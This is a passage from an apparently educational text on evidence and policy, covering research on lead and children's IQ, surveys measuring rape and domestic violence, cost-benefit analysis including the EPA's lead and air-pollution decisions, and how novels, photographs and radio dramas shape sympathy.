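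Nobody would notice a 4-point drop in one child's IQ, but the same drop across a whole population would nearly double the share of people who score below 70. IQ tests are designed so that scores average 100, with a standard deviation of 15, which puts about 2.3 percent of people below 70. If everyone's score fell by 4 points, about 4.2 percent would be below 70.

The researchers measured lead and intelligence at about the same age, so they could not rule out that lower ability had led some children to swallow more paint dust. This weakness is easy to see using Hill's list, but critics focused on other points. The psychologist Claire Ernhart told Education Week (1992) that Needleman had left about 100 children out of his final results and had not properly accounted for other influences on intelligence.

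In 1983 an expert panel advising the Environmental Protection Agency decided that Needleman's study neither supported nor refuted his claim that lead was linked to IQ. Needleman and the agency's staff reanalysed the data, and the agency's scientific advisers then accepted the link. The research also supported a 1985 rule that cut lead in gasoline.

The dispute resumed in 1990, when the government sued three companies over lead pollution in Utah. Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, were witnesses for the companies and spent two days examining Needleman's printouts. They then wrote a long complaint against him, which a lawyer sent to the National Institutes of Health. Needleman recounts in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (1992) that the lawyer's firm had represented makers of leaded gasoline and that Ernhart had received grants from a lead industry body. He had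 earlier refused to give the industry his data because he expected it to distort them, but his refusal also made his work harder to check.

The University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman worked, wanted a private hearing. He demanded an open one, nearly 400 scientists signed a petition supporting him, and the university agreed. At the hearing he produced a line of computer code that had excluded every child with a head injury, a history of lead poisoning or a first language other than English. This was good evidence that he had not picked children one by one, though it did not prove when he had chosen the rule. Scarr agreed that she had suspicions but no specific charge of misconduct. In May 1992 the hearing board unanimously found no misconduct.

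According to Education Week (1994), federal investigators reached the same verdict two years later, but they also found errors and said that Needleman had misrepresented his work in several articles. The critics' links to industry were a reason to scrutinize their complaint, but did not make it wrong. Better evidence came from researchers whose work did not depend on Needleman's records.

Several teams have followed children from birth, measuring lead in their blood before testing their intelligence. In one group of 172 American children, each additional 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood was associated with an IQ 4.6 points lower, after the researchers allowed for the mother's IQ and the quality of the home. Combined data on 1,333 children in seven such studies suggest that the first few micrograms do the most harm. IQ was about 4 points lower at 10 micrograms than at 2.4, but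 only about 2 points lower at 20 than at 10. The researchers later corrected some errors in the data, which hardly changed the result. The estimate for low lead levels is less certain because only 244 of the children had always stayed below 10 micrograms.

Parents affect a child's IQ more than lead does, and researchers can't measure everything that parents do. Animal experiments avoid this problem, and monkeys given low doses of lead had lasting trouble learning. In a trial, Walter Rogan and colleagues (2001) gave 780 children with raised lead levels either a drug that removes lead or a placebo. The drug lowered the lead in their blood but did not improve their test scores. The most likely explanation is that the damage is permanent, in which case only prevention works.

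### Who pays, and how much lead is too much

Epidemiologists can estimate how many IQ points children lose to lead exposure, but they cannot use the same methods to decide who is to blame. A child may swallow dust from paint that one company made, a builder applied, a landlord neglected and the government allowed, and courts have disagreed about whether paint makers are responsible. In 2008 Rhode Island's Supreme Court threw out a verdict against three former paint makers, partly because they had no control over the paint by the time it harmed children. California courts held three companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing the danger, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million.

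A dose-response curve cannot show how much risk is acceptable. In the 1960s American doctors generally tolerated up to 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre in a child's blood. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lowered its threshold for concern to 10 in 1991 and to 3.5 in 2021. The current figure identifies the 2.5 percent of young children with the most lead in their blood and is not a safe level. If every dose does some harm, someone has to decide how much money to spend on removing the next microgram.

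Hill thought that the strength of evidence people should demand before acting depends on how much harm the action could do. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, since a mistake would do no great harm. But he wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people stop smoking or give up a fuel they liked to burn at home. Someone who cares more about health than about free choice could accept all his data and require less evidence.

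### Asking about acts

Lead harmed children who had no diagnosis, and surveys of violence have found that many rape victims do not call what happened to them rape. Police files miss most rapes because most victims never report them. For years the main American crime survey also missed many, because it asked about attacks in general and relied on women to bring up rape themselves.

For *The Scope of Rape* (1987), Mary Koss, Christine Gidycz and Nadine Wisniewski asked 6,159 students at 32 American colleges about specific acts. For instance, they asked women whether they had had intercourse when they didn't want to because a man used or threatened physical force. Since the age of 14, 15.4 percent of the women had experienced an act that met a legal definition of rape, and another 12.1 percent an attempt. Only 27 percent of the women whose experience met the definition of rape called it rape.

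The men's answers are useful because the men were reporting conduct that reflected badly on them, though they did so anonymously. About 4.4 percent reported having done something that met the definition. This is well below the women's figure, but the men had strong reasons to understate, and some may have assaulted several women or not recognised that a woman had refused.

Neil Gilbert, a professor of social welfare at Berkeley, objected in the early 1990s that the researchers had overruled the women's own judgment of what had happened to them. He argued that if nearly three quarters of the women counted as victims did not think they had been raped, the definition was probably too broad. He also criticized a question about unwanted intercourse "because a man gave you alcohol or drugs", which might include a woman who had a few drinks and later regretted having sex.

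Koss and her supporters replied that the law defines rape by what someone did and whether the other person consented, and that many women thought of rape only as an attack by a stranger. This answers Gilbert's first objection, because a victim does not need to know the legal name of a crime, but it does not answer his second, because a legal definition does not make an ambiguous question clear. Koss and other researchers later reworded the question to ask about someone taking advantage of a person too drunk to stop what was happening.

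In *The Sexual Victimization of College Women* (2000), Bonnie Fisher, Francis Cullen and Michael Turner tested the effect of question wording. They surveyed two national samples of about 4,400 women each, asking the first detailed questions about acts and the second questions modelled on the government's crime survey. In the first sample, 1.7 percent reported a completed rape in the current academic year, compared with 0.16 percent in the second.

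The researchers also asked about each incident in more detail before classifying it, which reduced the risk of misreading a yes answer. Of the 86 incidents they counted as completed rape, the women called 40 rape and 42 not rape, and were unsure about four. Fisher and her colleagues published the women's answers alongside their own count, so readers can see how many cases depend on the researchers' definition.

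Survey questions that count violent acts can also hide who is responsible, as the word "typhus" did. In 1975 the sociologist Murray Straus and his colleagues asked 2,143 married or cohabiting Americans about slaps, kicks, beatings and other violence at home. In the past year, 12.1 percent of wives and 11.6 percent of husbands had suffered at least one such act. Critics objected that a slap in self-defence counted the same as the beating that provoked it, and that the list left out fear and injury. In a later survey by Straus, women whose partners had assaulted them were several times as likely as assaulted men to need a doctor. The totals for wives and husbands probably were similar, but they were a poor measure of who was in danger.

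The World Health Organization published its latest global estimates in November 2025, using surveys from 168 countries. It estimated that 840 million women, nearly one in three, had experienced physical or sexual violence from a partner, or sexual violence from someone else, since the age of 15. Partners had attacked 316 million women in the previous 12 months. It found that the lifetime share had barely changed since 2000.

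Differences between countries are harder to interpret, because women's answers depend on who asks and who might overhear. Mary Ellsberg and colleagues (2001) compared three surveys from Nicaragua in the 1990s. In a general health survey, 28 percent of women who had ever had a husband or live-in partner said that a partner had been physically violent. In two surveys designed to study violence, with specially trained interviewers and more attention to privacy, the figures were 52 percent in the city of León and 69 percent in Managua. Ellsberg and her colleagues thought most of the gap came from women's willingness to talk, though some of it may reflect real differences between places. One country can therefore look more violent than another because its interviewers were better trained.

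## Weighing costs against lives

A government that wants to reduce the lead in children's blood has to decide how much to spend on it, and epidemiology can't settle that. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts express every effect of a decision in money, including illnesses and deaths, then subtract the costs from the benefits. In doing so, they weigh deaths against everything else people care about, which a count of deaths leaves to the reader. Readers of a cost-benefit analysis therefore need to check its moral assumptions as well as its facts.

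### From a list of effects to one number

Analysts start by listing everything the decision would change, compared with what would happen without it. They estimate the size of each effect, in tons of pollution, hospital visits or deaths, and put a money value on each. Then they discount the effects that come later, add everything up, and repeat the calculation with different assumptions to see whether the answer changes. The total is the net present value:

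NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate. The sum runs from the present (t = 0) to the last year in which the decision has an effect. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American group, gives the example of $100 next year, which is worth $97 today at a rate of 3 percent.

Suppose a town can spend $80 million now on a filter that would prevent one expected death in each of the next ten years, and its analysts value each death prevented at $10 million. Discounted at 3 percent a year, the benefits are worth $85.3 million today, which is $5.3 million more than the filter costs. At 7 percent, they are worth $70.2 million, or $9.8 million less than the cost. Under American guidelines issued in 2003, agencies should show results at both rates.

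Over long periods the discount rate can matter more than anything else in the calculation. At 7 percent, preventing a death a century from now is worth about $11,500 today. The Center for Progressive Reform accepts discounting for investments but questions whether the same logic applies to long life and good health. Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin gave the best-known reply in 1983. If money earns interest and a death counts the same in every year, it is always better to invest the money and save more people later, so nobody is ever saved. This is a good argument for discounting deaths if one discounts money, but it does not show which rate is right, and choosing r is partly a moral decision, like choosing α in the poverty index.

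### A price for small risks

Economists used to value a death by the earnings lost, which put almost no value on the lives of retired people. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed an alternative in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He observed that people would send money for an operation on one sick girl, but would hardly react to news that worse hospitals would cause a few more deaths among patients nobody could name. Most public safety decisions are like the hospital case, because they slightly change the risks of many people. Schelling therefore argued that the government should ask what a small reduction in risk is worth to the people who face it.

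The value of a statistical life (VSL) follows from this idea. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die:

VSL = payment / reduction in risk = $100 / (1/100,000) = $10 million

In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) stress that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is not the value of a human life. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a tiny risk would not agree to die for $10 million.

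Economists estimate the VSL partly from the choices people make. If workers get an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, the VSL is again $10 million. This holds only if the workers know the risk and could have taken a safer job, which is not true of many workers.

Other estimates come from surveys, which can go wrong in the same way as the bird survey in Atlanta. If people would pay $100 to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, and still only $100 to cut it by 2 in 100,000, the VSL is $10 million or $5 million depending on which question the researcher asked. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed such surveys in 1999 and found that the amount people said they would pay usually rose much less than proportionally with the reduction in risk.

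Hubbell and Krupnick reply that expert panels have examined the VSL for decades, and that a 2025 review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covered 277 studies from 49 countries. Adding more studies does not correct a flaw they all share, but surveys and wage studies have different weaknesses, so using both is a partial check. American agencies now generally use values above $10 million, though it is safer to treat any such figure as the middle of a wide range.

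### When the winners do not pay the losers

Adding up everyone's gains and losses requires a rule for decisions that help some people and hurt others. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks supplied the usual one in 1939, based on payments that could be made but don't have to be. Under Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still be better off. Under Hicks's version, it is an improvement if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up.

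Coplan (2018), in *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis*, objects that a business cannot justify doing $1 of harm to a member of the public because prevention would cost it $2, if the victim gets nothing. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis answer that most people gain overall across many decisions. That is plausible if different people bear the losses each time, but not if incinerators keep being built in the same neighbourhoods.

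The test also treats a dollar as equally important to everyone, although a poor household usually needs it more. Distributional weights correct for this by counting gains and losses to poorer people more heavily. A common formula is:

weight = (median income / household's income)^ε

where ε (epsilon) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as income rises. When ε is 0, all dollars count equally.

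A hypothetical city moves its lorry traffic from a rich northern district to a poor southern one. Each northern household would pay $120 a year for the quiet, and each southern household would need $80 a year to make up for the noise. The median income is $50,000 and ε is 1.4.

| | North | South | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Income | $100,000 | $25,000 | |
| Effect on each household | +$120 | −$80 | |
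| Unweighted total | +$120,000 | −$80,000 | **+$40,000** |
| Weight | 0.38 | 2.64 | |
| Weighted total | +$45,000 | −$211,000 | **−$166,000** |

The new route passes the cost-benefit test without weights but fails once they are applied. Any ε above about 0.3 reverses the result, so the verdict does not depend on the exact figure. If the northern households actually paid each southern household $100, both districts would gain and weights would be unnecessary.

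The economist Arnold Harberger warned in 1978 that weights can justify great waste. With the weights in the table, a scheme that took $6 from each northern household and delivered only $1 to each southern one would pass. Many economists prefer to choose projects without weights and help the poor through taxes and benefits, which usually waste less. Their argument is strong only where the government actually compensates people.

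American policy on weights has changed twice in recent years. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on cost-benefit analysis. A revision in November 2023 allowed but did not require agencies to weight effects by income, and suggested 1.4 for ε. It also lowered the main discount rate to 2 percent. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to replace that version with the one from 2003, which calls for a description of who gains and who loses but does not provide for income weights.

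### The 1985 decision on lead in gasoline

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis most often cite the case of leaded gasoline, where the analysis led to stricter regulation. Refiners had added lead to gasoline since the 1920s as a cheap way to raise octane and stop engines from knocking. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) soon considered relaxing its limits on lead. After strong opposition, it instead tightened the limits to 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline.

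After new leaders took over at the EPA in 1983, its deputy head, Alvin Alm, asked the agency's economists to study a much larger cut. An economist involved in the work recalled that Alm wanted to show that cost-benefit analysis was more than a sophisticated way of refusing new rules (Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey, 2005, *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions*).

Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, used a computer model of the refining industry to estimate the cost of a stricter limit on lead. They ran the model once with the existing limit and once with a limit of 0.10 grams. The difference, $608 million, was the estimated cost for 1986. Any excessive optimism in the model affected both runs, so much of it cancelled out.

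To estimate the benefits to children, they compared gasoline sales with blood samples from a large national survey taken between 1976 and 1980. Lead in people's blood rose each summer, when they drove more, and fell over the years as refiners used less lead. Gasoline accounted for about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s. Researchers also ran experiments in which they changed the mix of isotopes in gasoline lead so that they could recognise it in people's blood. The experiments gave similar results, which made it unlikely that lead in gasoline and lead in blood had risen and fallen together by coincidence.

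Schwartz and colleagues predicted that the new limit would keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1986. They valued each case at $3,500, with $900 for medical care and $2,600 for remedial teaching, both averaged over all the children. The total of about $600 million left out children already below 25 micrograms and any lasting loss of intelligence of the kind Needleman had reported.

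| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's health | 600 |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Other pollutants | 222 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefits** | **7,821** |
| Refining costs | 608 |
| **Net benefits** | **7,213** |
| **Net benefits without blood pressure** | **1,316** |

The figure for blood pressure was the most doubtful. It came from new studies linking lead to high blood pressure. Schwartz and colleagues used them to predict 5,160 fewer deaths among white men aged 40 to 59. They valued each death avoided at $1 million, although the EPA's guidelines allowed anything from $400,000 to $7 million. Other scientists had not had time to review the studies, so the agency published the estimate but did not rely on it.

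The rule limiting lead in gasoline was worthwhile even without putting a price on lives or any other health effect. Lead corroded exhaust pipes and fouled spark plugs, and the savings on maintenance and fuel came to $1,101 million, far more than the cost of the rule. The analysts also varied their assumption about how many drivers would keep putting leaded gasoline into cars built for unleaded, which ruined the cars' pollution controls. Under every assumption they tried, net benefits were highest at the strictest limit they considered.

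The analysis changed the rule. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that the EPA first studied reaching 0.10 grams by 1988, but the results suggested that refiners could go further. In August 1984 the agency proposed reaching that limit by January 1986. The final rule set a limit of 0.50 grams from July 1985 and 0.10 from the following January. Refiners that cut early could save credits for later or sell them to slower competitors. The White House budget office supported the plan, and by then most refiners accepted the reasons for it, though small refiners and the makers of lead additives remained opposed. A full ban followed in 1996.

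Clark (1987), in *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, credited the study of lead with a potential gain of $6.7 billion, the largest from the fifteen analyses the agency had done for major rules since 1981. Although the EPA was reviewing its own work, it also reported less flattering results, including that only six of the fifteen analyses had put money values on net benefits.

### Would the method have blocked the first limits?

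Ackerman and colleagues argue that the 1985 analysis came too late to prove that the method is neutral. In December 1973 the EPA had ordered large refineries to remove about 80 percent of the lead from their gasoline by 1979. It acted under a 1970 law that required it to regulate fuel additives that would endanger public health, and it admitted that it had not quantified the benefits. Nobody could yet say how far children's blood lead would fall if refiners used less lead. The 1985 team could do so only because lead use had since dropped sharply. If the EPA had needed a favourable cost-benefit analysis in 1973, Ackerman and colleagues write, "we might still be waiting now".

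In *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Carlin (2005) replied that nobody knows how a 1973 analysis would have turned out. He argued that analysts could have made reasonable assumptions about the missing numbers, and that the first cuts in a pollutant are usually the cheapest. He added that an agency takes such analyses only as advice and may still choose caution. Carlin was an economist at the EPA and had a personal stake in the dispute, since Ackerman and colleagues had also attacked a study he co-wrote in the 1960s.

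The dates weaken one part of the critics' case. As Newell and Rogers explain, the EPA postponed the 1973 limits until October 1979, when the national blood survey was almost over. Much of the earlier fall in lead came from new cars, which needed unleaded gasoline from the 1975 model year because lead destroys catalytic converters. The survey would therefore probably have shown a drop in blood lead even if a cost-benefit test had blocked the limits on refiners. But Congress had also passed the law behind the new cars without a cost-benefit analysis, so the critics are still right that regulation came first and produced the evidence.

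The low cost of the 1973 limits supports Carlin's argument. The EPA expected them to add less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of a gallon of gasoline. Americans then used roughly 100 billion gallons a year, so the annual cost was at most about $100 million. An analyst who could not estimate the benefits could still have asked how large they would need to be to match that cost. At the 1985 value per child, adjusted for inflation, the limits would have needed to protect around 60,000 children a year. Many officials would have thought that likely, given how much lead was in city air and dust.

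But none of them could have proved it. The EPA conceded in 1973 that the evidence did not conclusively show that airborne lead was a health problem on its own. The dispute therefore depends on what happens when the benefits are unknown. If an agency must prove that benefits exceed costs before it acts, Ackerman and colleagues are probably right that the first limits would have failed. Reagan's 1981 order came close to that standard by barring agencies, as far as the law allowed, from regulating unless benefits outweighed costs. If the analysis is only advice, a calculation like the one above might have strengthened the case for acting.

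Carlin concedes more about another of the critics' examples, the strict limit American regulators set in 1974 on vinyl chloride, which causes cancer in plastics workers. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that the limit would have failed a cost-benefit analysis at the time, because industry overestimated the costs and nobody yet knew the full benefits. He still prefers that regulators know when they are taking a leap of faith. That is a good reason to do the analysis, and equally to let regulators depart from its result.

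### What people can't or won't pay for

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. In 1995 economists working on a report for the UN's climate panel valued a death in a rich country at least ten times as highly as one in a poor country, and several governments protested. Agencies usually avoid such differences within a country by using one value of a statistical life for everyone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that a single value does not always help the poor. If a factory's owners pay for cleaner air, its poor neighbours gain from a value higher than their own willingness to pay would imply. If the neighbours pay through higher rents, they may get more safety than they want to buy and have less money left for food.

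Spending can also be a poor guide to what people value. Ackerman and colleagues describe how the economist Randall Lutter tried to value lower lead levels by what parents spent on treatment to remove lead from their children's blood. He concluded that the EPA had overstated the benefits, perhaps as much as eightfold. But doctors had shown that the treatment worked only for severe poisoning, so parents of children with less lead in their blood had little reason to buy it, however much they cared about lead.

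Ackerman and colleagues also object that life, health and nature have no meaningful price. The usual reply is that every decision implies one. A council that refuses to spend $1 million on a crossing expected to prevent one death has limited what it will pay to save a life, even if it never states the limit, and people can challenge a stated limit more easily. This reply is convincing for small risks spread over many people, where some limit is unavoidable.

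Cost-benefit analysis is less convincing when the question is what people are entitled to. An analysis of the slave trade in 1790 would have counted the profits of Liverpool's merchants in full. The captives owned nothing, so they could have paid nothing for their freedom. An economist could ask instead what sum they would have accepted to give it up, and for many no sum would have been enough. But to choose between asking what the captives could pay and what they would accept, analysts would first have had to decide whether the captives had a right to be free, which was what people were arguing about.

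Cost-benefit analysis also tends to leave out effects that have no price. In the 1960s the US government planned two dams that would have flooded parts of the Grand Canyon. Its engineers compared them with coal, oil or gas plants and found that each dam's benefits were about twice its costs. Carlin and a colleague compared them with nuclear plants, which seemed very cheap at the time, and found the dams slightly uneconomic. Their study helped to defeat the plan. According to Ackerman and colleagues, both sides put almost no value on the canyon itself, so the right decision depended on a forecast of nuclear costs that soon proved far too low. Carlin answers that he used the prices suppliers were offering, but this doesn't justify leaving out the canyon's value.

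Defenders of the method reply that analysts can describe such effects in words, and the EPA tells them in its guidelines to include important benefits that they cannot express in money. But readers who go straight to the total, as ministers and journalists often do, will in effect count those benefits as zero.

### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

On 12 January 2026 the EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing two common air pollutants, ozone and fine particles. Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and can cause fatal heart and lung disease. According to Hubbell and Krupnick, most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for several decades had come from preventing deaths from these two pollutants.

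The change appeared in EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on gas turbines. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* reports that the agency estimated the rule would cost industry about $22.6 million a year but put no dollar value on its health effects. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) adds that the change covers all proposals from the agency's air office.

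The EPA's reason was that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It said it would keep counting tons of emissions and return to money values once it was confident enough in the modelling. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that leaving out the money values did not mean ignoring people's health. But a figure in tons does not show how many people will die, and nobody can subtract it from a cost in dollars.

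Hubbell and Krupnick work at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, and Hubbell once led the EPA team that built its software for estimating these benefits. He is therefore defending his own work, but their main arguments are easy to check:

- The EPA had published ranges and probability distributions for decades, and outside scientific panels had repeatedly approved its methods.
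- Costs are uncertain too. The turbine analysis spends six lines on that uncertainty, admits that its costs may be too high, and still gives a figure.
- The EPA suggested that benefits may not be valid where the air already meets the national standard. But the standard is a policy choice, and studies keep finding deaths below it.
- The EPA also questioned counting fewer deaths from fine particles when a rule is aimed at another pollutant. Those people would be just as dead without the rule.

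The agency's complaint has some basis. When it tightened the standard for fine particles in 2024, it promised in a press release "up to 4,500" fewer premature deaths and "as much as $77" in benefits for every dollar spent. Those are the top ends of ranges, and many readers would have taken them for predictions. Publishing the whole range would fix that. Publishing the costs and leaving the benefits blank is a worse distortion, because it makes almost any rule look like a pure loss.

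The courts may not force the EPA to change course. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at the firm Bracewell who ran the agency's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that the EPA has to consider both costs and benefits, but that judges have not told it how (Bracewell, 2026). In June, however, the agency lost a related case when a federal appeals court refused to let it abandon the 2024 standard. *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (Daly, 2026) reports that the EPA had argued its previous leaders acted unreasonably by failing to consider the cost to businesses.

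The largest test of the new policy so far is the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. According to Jones (2026), in *EPA Emissions Repeal*, the EPA signed it on 14 September 2026, claimed savings of about $310 billion, and scheduled part of it to take effect on 16 November. Plants that burn more coal and gas also emit more of the pollutants that form fine particles and ozone. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, whose researchers again included Hubbell, put the health benefits lost through the repeal at more than twice the EPA's savings. It also estimated that the added pollution from this repeal and the rollback of vehicle standards, some of it still only proposed, would together cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050.

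## Novels, pictures and broadcasts that change sympathy

An estimate of 95,000 premature deaths shows the size of a loss but not what any of those people will go through. Novels, photographs, films and broadcasts can give an audience some sense of that. They act on feeling more directly than any other moral instrument, and people have used them for both good and terrible causes.

The usual account of how novels, pictures and broadcasts change sympathy has three steps. A story or picture puts the audience in another person's position, and the audience feels something of what that person feels. That feeling then changes either their attitude to the whole group the person belongs to or their idea of how people around them behave and ought to behave, which psychologists call a social norm. The process can stop at any step. A reader may follow a character's thoughts without caring what happens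 to her, or pity one refugee and still dislike refugees in general.

In 1997 Daniel Batson and colleagues tested whether feeling for one member of a group improves attitudes towards the whole group. They played students an interview with a young woman who had AIDS, and asked some to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. Those asked to imagine her feelings later reported warmer attitudes towards people with AIDS in general. When the interview was with a convicted murderer, the two sets of students differed little at first, but a difference appeared when the researchers telephoned them a week or two later. The experiment measured students' stated opinions, and historians have made much larger claims for novels.

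### Letters from a servant girl

Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) consists mostly of letters from a fifteen-year-old maidservant whose employer locks her up and tries to rape her. The American Prospect quotes a French cleric who wrote in 1742, "You cannot go into a house without finding a Pamela."

In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt argues that *Pamela*, Richardson's *Clarissa* (1747–48) and Rousseau's *Julie* (1761) helped to make human rights thinkable. All three novels are written as letters, so readers hear from the characters directly, without a narrator. Gentlemen who read them followed the thoughts of a servant or a young woman for hundreds of pages and found those thoughts much like their own. In Hunt's view, people who had learned to see others as like themselves could later find it self-evident that all men had equal rights. She thinks published accounts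 of torture had a similar effect by changing how readers thought about pain.

David A. Bell, reviewing Hunt's book in the London Review of Books, noted that she did not choose the fiction that dealt most directly with injustice, such as Voltaire's *Candide*. The novels she chose are about private lives and loves. This fits her theory, which concerns a change in how readers saw other people and not in their political opinions, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

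Hunt asks whether it can be a coincidence that the three novels came out just before the declarations of rights of 1776 and 1789. It could be, because much else happened in those decades. The decline of torture, for example, is hard to attribute to the novels. Frederick the Great abolished most judicial torture in Prussia in June 1740, five months before Richardson published *Pamela*. The legal historian John Langbein argued in 1977 that European judges had already begun to need torture less, because new rules let them punish a suspect on weaker evidence than a confession.

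Thomas Jefferson is evidence for both sides. In 1771 he recommended all three novels in a list of books for a relative, explaining that fiction exercises the reader's moral feelings. Five years later he wrote that all men are created equal. But he also held more than 600 people in slavery over his lifetime, so any sympathy he learned from the novels did not extend to them.

According to the Harvard Gazette (2008), Hunt also gave weight to political upheavals, and said that declaring rights "had a logic all its own". Her thesis is plausible if novels are taken as one cause among several, but no experiment can test what would have happened in the eighteenth century without Richardson's novels. Psychologists have instead tested a narrower claim, that reading fiction makes people better at understanding others.

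### Fiction in the laboratory

In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in the journal *Science* that people who had just read literary fiction for a few minutes scored higher on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Their five experiments compared people who read a short literary passage with people who read something else, such as popular fiction or nonfiction. In the best-known test, people look at 36 photographs of pairs of eyes and choose which of four words describes each person's state of mind.

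Later studies failed to reproduce Kidd and Castano's result. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) combined the work of three research groups, with 792 participants, and found that reading literary passages gave no advantage on the eyes test. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with larger samples, and Kidd and Castano's was one of the eight that failed to replicate.

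David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir pooled 14 experiments in the same year and found a small benefit from reading fiction of any kind, between 0.15 and 0.16 standard deviations. If the benefit is real, a randomly chosen person who has just read fiction would outscore one who hasn't about 54 percent of the time, rather than 50 percent. A more recent review, *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, puts the effect on such tests at 0.27, but it covers only eight studies and its interval runs from 0.10 to 0.44. Both figures may be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish small experiments that find nothing. Habitual readers of fiction also do slightly better on these tests, though this may be because people interested in other minds read more novels.

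Even a solid result would cover only part of what Hunt describes. Pino and Mazza (2016), in *The Use of “Literary Fiction” to Promote Mentalizing Ability*, distinguish working out what someone feels from sharing the feeling. A person can be good at the first and use it to harm others, as a blackmailer does. None of these experiments could show what twenty years of reading novels does to a person, or to a society in which many people read them.

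### The Congo photographs

Campaigners usually show their audience particular victims rather than wait for people to become better judges of character in general. In May 1904 a man named Nsala came to a mission station in the Congo Free State carrying the severed hand and foot of his five-year-old daughter. Militiamen working for the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company (ABIR) had killed her. Alice Seeley Harris, a British missionary, photographed him sitting on the veranda, looking at the hand and foot.

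King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State and forced its people to collect rubber. According to Antislavery Usable Past, an online archive, his private army used murder, mutilation, rape and hostage-taking to enforce quotas. Soldiers often had to bring back a hand to account for each bullet they fired.

The case against Leopold was already in print when Harris took her picture. E. D. Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping line, had noticed that ships came back from the Congo full of rubber and ivory but carried little there except guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the workers. In 1903 the British consul, Roger Casement, travelled up the river and took statements from witnesses, and the government published his report in February 1904. Casement and Morel founded the Congo Reform Association that year.

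The documents did not hold the public's attention for long. According to the archive's page on the *Congo Atrocity Lantern Lecture*, the campaign's early success was fading by 1905, when Harris and her husband John took up the cause in Britain. They and other speakers showed the photographs as lantern slides. Richard Benjamin, then head of Liverpool's slavery museum, told VICE there were "literally hundreds of talks around the country". Also in 1905, a commission appointed by Leopold himself confirmed the main abuses after hearing many witnesses, including the Harrises. Belgium took the colony from him in 1908.

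Digital Camera World's *Alice Seeley Harris took her camera to the Congo on her honeymoon* credits a photograph with helping "to end one of history's greatest wrongs". "Helping" is probably fair. The pictures brought people to meetings, but Leopold found it much harder to dismiss the findings of a commission he had appointed himself.

In a 1905 satire, Mark Twain had Leopold complain that the Kodak was the only witness he couldn't bribe. But a photograph of an injury can leave out the most important fact, which is who or what caused it. Casement's report said that a company sentry had cut off the hand of a boy called Epondo. Congo officials then produced a statement in which the boy said that a wild boar had bitten him. A photograph of Epondo couldn't settle which account was true. The picture of Nsala doesn't show who killed his daughter either. Viewers had to rely on the caption, which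 was based on what witnesses had told the missionaries.

The pictures also shaped how British audiences saw Africans. People at a lantern lecture could pity the Congolese without hearing one of them speak. *Decomposing the Colonial Gaze*, another page from the archive, criticises humanitarian photography for tending to "erase the individual and present a suffering mass", much as the plan of the *Brookes* had done with its rows of identical figures.

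### A radio drama in Rwanda

The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran a controlled trial of a radio drama, a test nobody ran on the lantern lectures, and reported it in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009). *Musekeweya*, or *New Dawn*, is a soap opera about two Rwandan villages that fall into violence over land. The story parallels the genocide of 1994, in which Hutu extremists and their followers killed about three quarters of the Tutsi minority. Its writers could not mention ethnic groups because the government would have censored them. The hero and heroine, a boy and girl from opposite villages, fall in love and start a peace movement.

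Paluck chose 12 communities and 40 adults in each, matched the communities in pairs, and randomly assigned one of each pair to listen to *New Dawn* and the other to a soap opera about health. Once a month for a year, research assistants brought a stereo and played four episodes to the group. People cried out when a character was beaten and called encouragement to the heroine. At the end, the researchers interviewed everyone and asked them to rate their agreement with each statement on a four-point scale.

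The researchers also secretly recorded how people made a real decision. At a farewell party, they gave each group a stereo and a set of cassettes, then noted what people said about how to share them.

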